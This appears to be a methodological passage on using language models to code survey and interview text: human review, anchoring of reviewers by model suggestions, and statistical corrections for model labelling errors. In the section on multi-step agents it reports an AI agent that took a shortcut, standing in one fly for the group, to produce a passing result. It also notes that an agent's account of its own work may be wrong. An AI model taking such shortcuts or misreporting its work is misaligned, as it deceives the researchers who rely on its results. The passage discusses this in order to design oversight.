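Marston and colleagues at KoboToolbox recommend dividing human review by theme, with spot checks for transcripts that the model has coded as food or medical treatment, and systematic review for those coded as physical safety, discrimination, income, or water and sanitation. Reviewers then spend more of their time on needs that models often misclassify and where a mistake could leave someone in danger.

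The tiers depend on the code the model assigned, so a coding error can put a transcript in the wrong tier. If a woman says that she no longer queues for food because men threaten her there, and the model codes this as food, the transcript gets only a spot check. Suppose 2,000 transcripts are coded as food and 40 are really about safety. A spot check of 100 would find about two. Systematic review of the safety category would find none of the 40, because they were coded as food.

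Marston and colleagues recognise that a food code can hide a safety problem, and they want software to also show analysts the secondary themes in each transcript. In the benchmark, though, the secondary themes came from human coders' ratings, which a new project doesn't have. A project could instead ask the model a separate yes/no question about every transcript, such as whether the speaker mentions any threat or unequal treatment, and send each transcript that gets a yes to a reviewer, whatever its main code. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

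Teams also need to adjust the tiers to the model they use. Food is in the lighter tier, yet six of the 14 models had disproportionate trouble with it. Education and "other" are in neither tier, although none of the models was good at recognising needs that belonged under "other". A team should base its tiers on its own test results and the harm a mistake could do.

Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo (2026), in *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection*, apply a similar idea to each step of the analysis. They propose automating a step less if an error would seriously damage the findings or if checking the AI's work takes a lot of effort. A person can quickly check whether a quotation supports a claim, so an AI system can do more of that work. Judging whether a recommendation fits the organisation takes deep knowledge of it, so people should keep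 that task.

A survey at Google asks employees about more than 100 internal tools and collects about 10,000 comments per round. A researcher wrote the codebook and coded 100 comments. The AI system coded another 900, and people verified all of them. These 1,000 examples then guided the system as it coded the remaining comments largely on its own, giving a clue from the text and a reason for each code. The system only suggested themes, with supporting quotations, and the researcher decided what to keep.

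Zhou and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well the arrangement worked. The people who verified the 900 comments also appear to have seen the AI's codes as they worked, which makes the examples less independent than labels from blind coding. The team lists as a weakness that the system never flagged ambiguous codes. They suggest that it should propose new codes when its confidence stays below 50% for a group of answers.

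Zhou and colleagues' two factors are sensible, but the housing survey shows that a team has to apply them to the whole result and not to one comment at a time. They consider coding a single comment low-risk and easy to check, and one missed report of discrimination hardly changes the survey's figure. But if the model keeps missing reports in which tenants don't name the discrimination, it misses 40% of the cases, and the headline figure is wrong. Missed cases also take more work to check than flagged ones. A reviewer can check a flag by reading one answer, but has to read all 9,600 unflagged answers to find every missed case.

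### Checks when an agent runs several steps

An AI agent takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as file editors and statistical software. The housing team could ask one to clean the answers, code them, compare groups of tenants and draft a report. A person who saw only the draft could not tell how the agent had handled the answers.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) identify four points at which people can step in: before they hand over the task, when the agent has made a plan, while it works, and when it delivers the output. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks, and one case shows why checking the output is not enough. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used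 a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result was within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

An AI agent analysing 10,000 answers about housing could take a similar shortcut by coding only 1,000 and applying the share that report discrimination to all 10,000. The resulting figure might be about right, but the agent would not have used 9,000 people's answers to produce it. The team can guard against this at each of the four points.

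Before the agent starts, the team should finalize the codebook, give the agent a copy of the data so that it can't alter the original, and require it to list any answers it discards. The team also has to decide how much of the method to specify in the prompt. In one small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt but cost more to run with a detailed one. The team should test the agent with the same prompt it will use for the real analysis.

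When the agent presents its plan, a researcher can see whether it will code every answer and in what order it will work. The order matters because translating before removing duplicates could turn two identical answers into two different ones.

The agent should stop after cleaning and again after coding, because later steps build on both. At the first stop, someone compares the number of rows before and after cleaning and reads a sample of the discarded answers. At the second, someone checks that every answer has a code and that the codes are attached to the right people. Passi and Singh describe an error this second check can catch. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one place. The program runs without an error message and the graphs look plausible. In the housing survey, such a shift would leave the overall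 share of discrimination at 4%, but each code would be attached to the next respondent, making the comparison between tenants born abroad and tenants born in the country meaningless. Keeping a respondent number next to every code and comparing about 20 rows with the original answers would reveal the error.

At the end, a researcher reruns the analysis from the saved files and traces the main figures back to the coded answers. Reading the agent's full log is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agent's own explanation of what it did can't replace the log because it may be incomplete or wrong. The team should therefore decide beforehand which few records it needs, such as row counts, the rules the agent applied and examples from each step, and have the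 agent save them as it works.

Passi and Singh base their advice on fieldwork and don't measure how many errors each check prevents. Every stop also takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. A stop is worthwhile only if the reviewer has the records, knowledge and authority to send the work back.

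## How reviewers should do the reading

Once the housing team has chosen which answers people will read, it has to decide whether reviewers should see the model's codes and approve or change them, or code the answers blind first. An experiment with crowdworkers suggests that approval may save no time, even though the model has already proposed a code, and can change the codes considerably.

### How a visible code changes the reviewer's own

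In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers (350 according to the published abstract) make over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. Of these excerpts, 200 came from New York discussions about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 200 from Boston discussions before the 2021 mayoral election. Five people coded each excerpt in each version of the task, using a codebook of 20 codes for New York and 41 for Boston. Control groups saw only the excerpts. The other groups also saw codes suggested by a model, which was a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in most cases and Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, in one. The suggestions appeared as a list, a list labelled as coming from AI, or options already highlighted.

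People did not work faster with suggestions. On the New York excerpts, they took an average of 54 seconds each without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. On the Boston excerpts, they took 72 and 84 seconds. They may have spent part of the extra time answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down, but it gives a team little reason to expect suggestions to save time.

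In the New York groups, people who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. (The paper contradicts itself on whether confidence also rose in Boston.) They did about as well as the control group on questions that checked their understanding, but those questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, so they could hardly show whether people deferred to the model on difficult excerpts.

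Seeing GPT-4's suggestions strongly affected which codes the coders chose. When the five coders could not see the suggestions, a majority of them chose, on average, 40% of the codes that GPT-4 had suggested for a New York excerpt. When they could see the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, and it made little difference whether they knew that the suggestions came from AI. This is anchoring, in which a suggestion people have already seen influences their own judgement. When the screen already highlighted GPT-4's codes, the share that all five coders chose rose from 8% to 38%. A team that looked only at agreement among its coders might have taken this increase for better coding.

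Anchoring also affected the apparent findings. Coders without suggestions found four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decision on data, while coders who saw GPT-4's list found 19. The higher count made this motive seem about as common as wanting to get back to normal.

The problem gets worse if the team uses such codes to test the model. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1, which combines precision and recall, against two sets of labels for the New York excerpts, one from people who had seen no suggestions and one from people who had seen GPT-4's list.

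| Code | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 codes | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's codes were the same in both comparisons, but the assisted labels were closer to them. The same could happen in the housing survey. In the random sample of 300 answers, the model flags nine of the 15 true cases and three other answers, so its F1 is 0.67. Suppose the people who make the reference labels see the model's codes, accept two of the three false flags and overlook four of the six missed cases. By their labels, the model now has 11 correct flags, one false flag and two missed cases. Its precision rises from 75% to 92%,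 its recall from 60% to 85% and its F1 to 0.88, although its codes have not changed. The test is circular because the model's codes have influenced the labels used to judge them.

The suggestions may have improved the labels. Crowdworkers overlook things, and in Hudde and Taflinger's study Claude Opus 4.5 coded more accurately than two master's students. The experiment can't rule this out because no expert judged whether the assisted or unassisted labels were better. But a team can't know whether to follow a model's suggestions until it has tested the model against independent labels. Agreement from a second model is only weak evidence here. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other more closely (an average F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unassisted coders' labels, so the models may have applied the codes in a similar way that people didn't.

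Specialists may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Both models are old, and a newer one would probably make better suggestions. But reviewers would also have more reason to trust it, which could make its remaining mistakes harder to notice.

### Coding first and comparing second

The simplest protection is to hide the model's code until the reviewer has recorded her own. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind at Duolingo, the language-learning company. The team wanted to label short fictional sentences for what they reveal about the speaker, such as being an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. Language experts had already labelled about 195,000 sentences under broad guidelines, but the results were inconsistent. The team wrote more detailed guidelines and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to label part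 of the collection. They then drew a subset in which the model's labels differed from the old ones about twice as often as they matched.

For each of 11 languages, one trained annotator relabelled the subset without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then checked some labels at random and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood.

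The people and the models had different weaknesses. The original annotators rarely assigned a wrong label, but they often missed labels that applied. Against the final labels, their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, while their recall was often around 0.5. The model found some of the sentences they had overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the team counts as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. The subset was deliberately chosen to contain many disagreements, and the guidelines had changed in the meantime, so the low recall does not show how often people ordinarily miss labels.

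People caught models relying on single words or making things up. The models labelled speakers as female because a sentence contained a feminine noun, or as parents because it mentioned somebody else's mom. They also inferred relationships and intentions that the sentence didn't support.

A second look can correct both the reviewer's coding and the model's. Suppose a tenant complains at length about damp and mentions in passing that the letting agent asked where she was "really from". A tired reviewer may code the answer as a complaint about damp. If the model flags the answer, the reviewer rereads it and finds the remark.

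Gao and colleagues had no comparison group of annotators who saw the model's answers first, so their study can't show how much anchoring the procedure prevents. Some bias also remains, because when reviewers reconsider only the answers on which they differ from the model, every change brings their codes closer to the model's. The housing team should therefore settle its reference labels before anyone sees the model's codes. In later reviews, it should keep each reviewer's first code and calculate agreement before and after the second look.

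### Why rare errors are easy to overlook

Reviewers may also miss errors because most of what they read is correct. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search for targets in displays somewhat like luggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues explained that after many displays without a target, people give up each search sooner. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says that rare targets usually lead to fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. This suggests that people also want more evidence before they report a target.

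Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools. People who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10%. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key.

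Such slips should matter less in slower work, but the evidence from radiology is mixed. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on their accuracy. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a later study in which researchers added 50 cancers and 50 normal cases to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) say that trained radiologists are among the people who miss more targets when targets are rare.

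Someone reviewing survey answers works more like a radiologist than like a participant in the luggage experiment, because she has about half a minute for each answer and the text stays on the screen until she moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between medical screening and older attention experiments, in which the signals were brief. But she is looking for a meaning rather than a shape, which these experiments didn't test. It is reasonable to expect that rare errors are also harder to find in text, but the 30% figure can't be applied there.

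In the housing survey, this would affect the review of unflagged answers more than the review of flagged ones. One in four of the model's flags is wrong, so a reviewer who reads the flagged answers often finds errors. Among the 9,600 unflagged answers, only 200, or 2%, are missed cases. If reviewers overlooked 30% of the missed cases in their sample, the team would on average estimate 140 missed cases instead of 200, and put the model's recall at 68% instead of 60%.

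Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that have failed in visual search, such as making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at yet. Having two people search has had mixed results. In their own experiments, adding displays with known targets throughout the task helped by making targets seem more common. But people got better mainly at finding targets that resembled the added ones.

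The housing team can shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together so that reports of discrimination are more common in the reviewer's pile. A pile of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged answers would contain about 81 true reports, or 20% instead of 2%. Survey totals would then need weighting because the sample was drawn by category. The effect may be limited, because the flagged reports probably mention discrimination explicitly more often than the missed ones. The team could add known reports that describe unequal treatment without calling it discrimination, which would also test whether reviewers notice them.

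### How much reading to ask for

A good procedure still fails if reviewers have no time to follow it. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe organisations where someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. By their estimate, the person who drafted a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and the shares are now reversed. Overloaded reviewers sometimes leave problems uncorrected. If experienced reviewers resign, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve the output more readily.

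Tate and Yang base this on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. They report no measurements, so their percentages are best read as impressions of business work. The risk they describe still applies to any project that budgets for the model's output but not for reading it.

The experiment with crowdworkers gives a better idea of how long coding takes. Its coders needed almost a minute per New York excerpt when they worked without suggestions. The excerpts averaged 592 characters, or roughly 100 words, and each came with seven questions. Half a minute seems reasonable for a short housing answer with one yes/no code but is probably too little for 20 codes. At a minute each, a sample of 300 answers takes five hours instead of two and a half.

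Coding the answers before seeing the model's codes adds little time if reviewers return only to disagreements. In the sample of 300, the model's codes differ from the correct ones on nine answers, so even at two minutes each, rechecking them takes 18 minutes. A longer codebook would produce many more disagreements, so the team should time a small batch before it promises a completion date.

If time runs short, the team should read fewer answers and report a wider confidence interval. Reading twice as many in a hurry would narrow the interval, but the interval would not account for errors the reviewers missed.

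How the team divides the work also matters. MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) warns that some tools may leave people with the tedious task of reviewing generated content, and recommends learning from occupations that have long supervised automated systems. A housing reviewer who also discusses hard cases and helps revise the codebook has a more interesting job than one who only clicks "accept", and is more likely to tell the team when a rule doesn't work.

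### Who should read what

Trained coders can handle categories with clear definitions, such as whether an answer mentions the rent. The team should use a test to choose the coders, because education alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the two master's students showed. Each candidate could code 50 answers with settled labels, including some that earlier coders had disagreed on. Someone who does poorly even after training can still help with other tasks, such as comparing transcripts with recordings, but shouldn't overrule the model.

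Reviewers need to know the language and the community to understand answers that imply their meaning. Gao and colleagues give the example of a speaker who mentions driving. In some countries this is evidence that the speaker is an adult, but in others teenagers may drive. In the housing survey, a local reviewer might know that agents send foreign applicants to one particular estate, and so recognise discrimination in the answer "They had nothing for me except the towers by the ring road."

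Reviewers with local knowledge still need shared rules. At Duolingo, the original labels for the speaker's gender agreed almost perfectly with the revised ones in Japanese and Italian, with kappas above 0.9, but in English and Chinese the kappas were below 0.1. The annotators had inferred gender in different ways, and the revised guidelines stopped them from assuming it based on the speaker's partner. If the housing team has one reader for Spanish and another for Arabic, both need the same written definition of discrimination and a regular meeting about borderline answers. Otherwise, a difference between Spanish and Arabic speakers may only reflect a difference between the two readers.

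Experienced qualitative researchers should review themes. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) had 18 researchers try an LLM tool for drawing themes from Reddit posts. The tool reduced their workload, but novices sometimes trusted its fluent output too much. Participants also often focused on checking the output rather than questioning their own assumptions. A reviewer can guard against this by reading a sample and writing down her own themes before opening the model's list. Schroeder and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts who had seen an LLM's list of topics drew up different lists from those who had not.

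Someone from outside the project should review the final claims. Team members who have worked with the themes for weeks know what a vague sentence is supposed to mean, so they may not notice when it claims more than the data support. The outsider should first receive the counts, the answers behind each claim and any answers that contradict it. She writes down her own conclusion before reading the one in the report. If the report's claim is stronger than hers, the team has to justify it or change it. This advice extends the case for blind coding to the review of claims, which the experiments did not test.

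### One review session

Suppose a reviewer has a little over an hour for 100 housing answers. A session could run as follows.

1. A coordinator draws 25 flagged and 75 unflagged answers, shuffles them and hides the model's codes. The reviewer rereads the definition of discrimination and a few borderline examples with settled codes.
2. The reviewer sees the survey question and one complete answer at a time, in the original language and with the recording if there is one. She chooses "yes", "no" or "unclear" and marks the words that decided it. Until she submits the batch, she can go back and correct a slip.
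3. The software locks her first codes. It then shows her the answers on which she and the model differ, together with the model's code and the passage that the model gave as its reason. She keeps or changes her code and states why.
4. An adjudicator receives all of these answers, including those on which the reviewer changed her mind, as well as the unclear ones and a few on which the reviewer and the model agreed. The adjudicator sees the reviewer's first code and the model's code without knowing which is which, and decides by the codebook.
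5. The reviewer and the coordinator spend ten minutes on problems that came up more than once. If they change a rule, they date the change and recheck earlier answers that it affects.

The Duolingo team kept the annotator's label when a case remained ambiguous. This protects the labels from the model's influence, but it also leaves some human mistakes uncorrected. The housing team can instead give answers that remain ambiguous the final code "unclear".

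An override is a final code that differs from the model's. The team should record it in a new field and leave the earlier codes as they are. For the woman who lost a viewing because of her accent, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Respondent number | 4127 |
| Model and prompt version | Main model, prompt 3 |
| Model's code | No discrimination |
| Reviewer's first code | Discrimination |
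| Reviewer's code after seeing the model's | Discrimination |
| Final code and who decided | Discrimination, adjudicator |
| Reason | Agent refused her after hearing her accent; a colleague got a viewing the same afternoon |
| Type of problem | Model missed unequal treatment that the respondent did not name |
| Follow-up | Search unflagged answers for similar comparisons with other applicants |

With such records, the team can count how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the model's code. If a reviewer almost always switches to the model's code, she may be careless on the first reading or too trusting on the second, and the adjudicator's decisions will help distinguish the two. The type of problem also matters. If ten overrides have the same cause, the team should improve the prompt or codebook as well as make the ten corrections.

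### When blind coding is not worth its cost

In the experiment with crowdworkers, one person coding without suggestions took no longer than one person coding with them. Having a second person code every text blind adds more work. Gao and colleagues judged this impractical with 11 languages and nine labels, so they relied on one annotator per language, random audits and the senior expert. They acknowledge that this limits what they can say about agreement between annotators. The housing team could use two blind coders for the reference labels, where agreement matters most, and one blind coder for routine sessions.

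Reviewers have to see the model's output for some checks, such as comparing a quotation with the transcript or a translation with the original. While the team is still improving the prompt, it can also read with the model's codes in view to learn what kinds of mistakes the model makes, provided that nobody uses those readings as test labels.

Approval can also be enough when a team wants to remove false flags and can tolerate a few that remain. Suppose reviewers go through all 400 flagged housing answers with the model's code in view, keep the 300 correct ones and wrongly accept 20 of the 100 false flags. Precision rises from 75% to 94%, which is enough for choosing quotations to read more closely. If the team wants to publish a count of these answers, a second person should code 50 of them, chosen at random and mixed with unflagged ones, blind, to see how many the first reviewer accepted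 too easily.

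## Correcting the results with the human-checked sample

Correcting only the errors that reviewers find in a sample can make the total less accurate, even when every correction is right. Suppose the housing team's reviewers check 200 of the 400 flagged answers and find that 50 don't report discrimination. They also check 600 of the 9,600 unflagged answers and find 12 missed cases. Correcting these 62 codes lowers the count from the model's 400 (4% of answers) to 362 (3.6%), but the true share is 5%.

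This happens because the team read half of the flagged answers but only one in 16 of the unflagged ones, so it removed half of the false flags but added only 6% of the missed cases. Reading 800 answers drawn at random from the whole survey would avoid that imbalance, but the team would fix only about 8% of each kind of error. The count would rise from 400 to roughly 408.

### Counting each error for the answers nobody read

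The team knows how it drew its sample, so it can work out how many errors the 62 represent. It checked one in two flagged answers, so each false flag it found counts for two. It checked one in 16 unflagged answers, so each missed case counts for 16. The corrected share is

$$\frac{400 - 50 \times 2 + 12 \times 16}{10{,}000} = \frac{492}{10{,}000} = 4.92\%$$

The same calculation gives every answer a corrected value:

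$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's label for answer $i$ and $y_i$ is the human label. Both are 1 for discrimination and 0 otherwise. $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked the answer and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the answer's chance of being checked.

| Answers | Number | Corrected value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not checked | 200 | 1 | 200 |
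| Flagged, checked, correct | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Flagged, checked, false flag | 50 | 1 − 1/0.5 = −1 | −50 |
| Unflagged, not checked | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, checked, correct | 588 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, checked, missed case | 12 | 0 + 1/0.0625 = 16 | 192 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 492 |

A value of 16 or −1 is useful only in sums and averages, not as a code for one person's answer. The model missed the woman who lost a viewing because of her accent. Her answer has a one in 16 chance of being in the sample. Its value is 16 if it is sampled and 0 if it isn't, so over all the samples the team might have drawn, it averages 1, the right label. A false flag gets −1 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0, also the right label. The model's label cancels out however inaccurate the model is.

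The correction works only if the team knows each answer's chance of being checked and that chance is greater than zero. If reviewers read only flagged answers, the sample can't represent cases that should have been flagged but weren't. If they choose answers that look odd, the team doesn't know the chance of selection and so can't divide by it to weight the results.

The standard error of the corrected count is

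$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2 \left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right) \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $h$ stands for the flagged and the unflagged answers in turn, $N_h$ is the number of answers in that group, $n_h$ is the number checked, and $p_h$ is the share of the checked answers that the model got wrong. This comes to about 54 answers, so the 95% confidence interval is 4.92% give or take 1.1 points. The interval still contains the model's 4%, so this sample alone can't prove that the model undercounts. It also relies on an approximation that would be poor if the reviewers had found only two or three missed cases.

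If the team had ignored the model and coded 800 random answers by hand, the margin would have been 1.4 points. The team would have needed about 1,400 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so the model's labels still save a good deal of reading even though they are biased.

### A difference between groups that doesn't exist

The model's errors can distort comparisons between groups more than they distort totals. Suppose 5,000 of the respondents were born in the country and 5,000 abroad, and 250 in each group report discrimination. Those born in the country usually call it discrimination, and the model finds 80% of their reports. Those born abroad more often describe what happened without calling it that, and the model finds 40%. Precision is 75% in both groups.

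| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 250 | 250 |
| Reports the model finds | 200 | 100 |
| False flags | 67 | 33 |
| All flags | 267 | 133 |
| Corrected count | 249 | 243 |

The model counts 5.3% of tenants born in the country and 2.7% of those born abroad as reporting discrimination. If there were no difference between these rates, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion surveys. The team would publish a highly significant difference between two groups that report discrimination equally often, even though the model's overall accuracy is still 97% and its recall still 60%. Collecting more answers would only make the false finding look more certain.

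Adjusting both counts by the overall precision and recall doesn't help, because it turns 267 and 133 into about 334 and 166, which is still two to one. The formula works because it uses the errors found within each group. Of the 12 missed cases in the sample, about three would come from tenants born in the country and nine from those born abroad. The 50 false flags would split into about 33 and 17. The corrected counts are then 249 and 243, a difference of 0.1 percentage points with a margin of about two points.

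The margin is wide, though. If 6% of one group and 4% of the other really reported discrimination, a sample of this size would fail to show the difference more than half the time.

### Three methods built on the formula

Statisticians have used corrections like this for missing data since the 1990s. Three recent methods apply them to labels made by machines.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) call their version design-based supervised learning, because the protection against bias comes from the design of the sample. Researchers select texts with known probabilities, and experts label them. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert's label from the LLM's label and anything else known about the text. Its prediction replaces $\hat{y}_i$ in the formula, and the corrected values become the outcome in the regression the researchers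 wanted to run. The method predicts each text's label with a model trained on other texts, so the text's own expert label doesn't affect its prediction.

In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also estimated how common a category was in real collections of texts. In a collection about misinformation, the open model Flan-UL2 labelled 78% of the texts correctly, but the share estimated from its labels was off by nine percentage points, and the intervals almost never contained the true share. After correction with 100 expert labels, the intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. In another collection, the model labelled only 57% of the texts correctly, and the corrected estimate was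 hardly better than the one from expert labels alone (a typical error of 4.9 points against 5.0).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced prediction-powered inference, which applies to predictions of any kind and makes no assumptions about how the model works. Their examples range from astronomy to census data. For an average and a simple random sample, the method reduces to the formula above.

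But when predictions are inaccurate, this basic version can do worse than the human labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges. Suppose the housing model flagged 900 answers and only 300 of them were right. With 800 random checks, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 1.9 points, against 1.4 points for the human labels by themselves. *PPI++* therefore gives the model's labels a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

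$$\tilde{y}_i = \lambda\hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \lambda\hat{y}_i)$$

A weight of 0 leaves the model out, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the bad housing model, that weight is about 0.3, which reduces the margin to 1.3 points.

The third method, confidence-driven inference, also changes which texts people read. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o how likely each of its labels was to be right. They trained a second model on the texts already checked to predict labeling errors from this stated confidence. Texts with a higher expected error were then more likely to be checked, in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error.

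The housing team could do something similar with a second model that marks 600 unflagged answers as doubtful, 120 of which are missed cases. It would use the square-root rule to divide its 800 checks into about 120 flagged answers, 160 doubtful ones and 520 others. This would reduce the margin from 1.1 to 0.8 points. Reviewers would check the doubtful answers at nearly five times the rate of the other unflagged ones, but this wouldn't bias the total because each error they found there would get proportionally less weight.

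Gligorić and colleagues tested the method by estimating five quantities from collections of online requests, headlines and news articles. The method used 500 human labels, and matching its precision with human labels alone would have taken 30% to 319% more. For the basic correction, which uses random checks and no weight, the equivalent range was from 17% fewer labels to 61% more.

Using GPT-4o's labels without correction reversed one result. Headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" appeared more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern, while the human labels showed that they were less likely to. GPT-4o agreed with people better on this collection than on any other, with a kappa of 0.57. Even when average agreement is good, a comparison can be wrong if the labeling errors differ between the groups being compared.

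In these methods, the model's label can be a probability instead of a yes or no. If the model gives an answer a 30% chance of reporting discrimination, the team can enter 0.3. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping these probabilities can materially change the precision of the corrected result. Fang and colleagues recommend existing software for the calculations, ppi_py in Python and dsl in R.

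### How often uncorrected labels mislead

The largest test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, whether or not anyone intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models do each one with several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the model's labels and compared the conclusions.

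| Conclusion from the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| No significant difference where the human labels show one | 32% | 59% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Combined risk | 31% | 50% |

Baumann and colleagues summarise the last row as wrong conclusions in about 31% of hypotheses for the best models, but it is half the sum of the three rows above it, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. A method that never found a difference would score 50%, and the smallest models did no better. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

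High F1 scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. High agreement among the human coders didn't predict a lower risk either. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. If the housing team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting group comparison, that comparison's p-value means very little. The team should choose the model and prompt before it looks at the comparison.

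The study also found that using 100 human labels and no model reduced false positives to around 10%. When human labels replaced the model's on the texts that people had checked, as in the count of 362 housing answers, false positives stayed between 30% and 40%. Confidence-driven inference reduced them to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did.

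That last figure is weaker evidence against correcting than it seems, because the comparison favors the mixtures. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model labels as certain, so it readily finds differences, including ones that don't exist. Baumann and colleagues describe the loss as an inherent trade-off, not a failure of the methods. The housing comparison, with its margin of two points, has the same problem. Leaving out the correction would hide that margin without reducing it, but more human labels would narrow it.

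### What the study counts as no difference

These error rates depend on what Baumann and colleagues treat as the truth. They count a hypothesis as having no difference if the regression on the human labels gives a p-value above 0.05. But some of the datasets contain only a few hundred texts, and a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in a sample that small.

The cut-off also turns small changes into errors. Suppose people read answers from two groups of 5,000 tenants and find 250 reports of discrimination in one and 210 in the other. The p-value is 0.056, so the study would record no difference. If a model finds 250 and 208, the p-value is 0.045 and the study would record a false positive, even though the two sets of labels may differ on only two answers. The blog post *Language Model Hacking* calls the focus on significance tests a fairly reasonable simplification that sometimes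 distracts from the core issue, for example when results are near the threshold. In the study, error rates approached 70% for p-values close to 0.05.

In the first of two checks, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the estimates from human and model labels differed significantly. They did in 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, depending on the model, and in 21% to 28% of the cases with a right one. So most of the wrong conclusions reflect real disagreement between the labels, but for a third or more, the researchers can't rule out that the two estimates were similar and just fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

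In the second check, they estimated how likely each difference was to exist and recalculated the error rates many times using those estimates. The combined risk hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose by more than ten points for GPT-4o, while the rate of missed differences fell. The overall finding therefore seems fairly solid, but the split between the two kinds of error is less certain.

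Neither check deals with mistakes in the human labels. The researchers generally removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their labels are cleaner than most projects' and their collections contain fewer ambiguous texts. They acknowledge that the real risk could be higher or lower than their estimate.

The models are also out of date, the newest in the study being GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The risk fell as models got larger, though with diminishing returns, and the models of 2026 probably do better. Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models, but they measured agreement with human coders and didn't count false findings. In Hudde and Taflinger's study of dating across party lines, newer models and people led to almost the same conclusion, but that was for one strong effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the large test with current models. Until someone does, the 31% is best read as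 a warning about uncorrected labels from 2024 and 2025, not as an error rate for the housing team's own model.

### When to correct and when to use human labels alone

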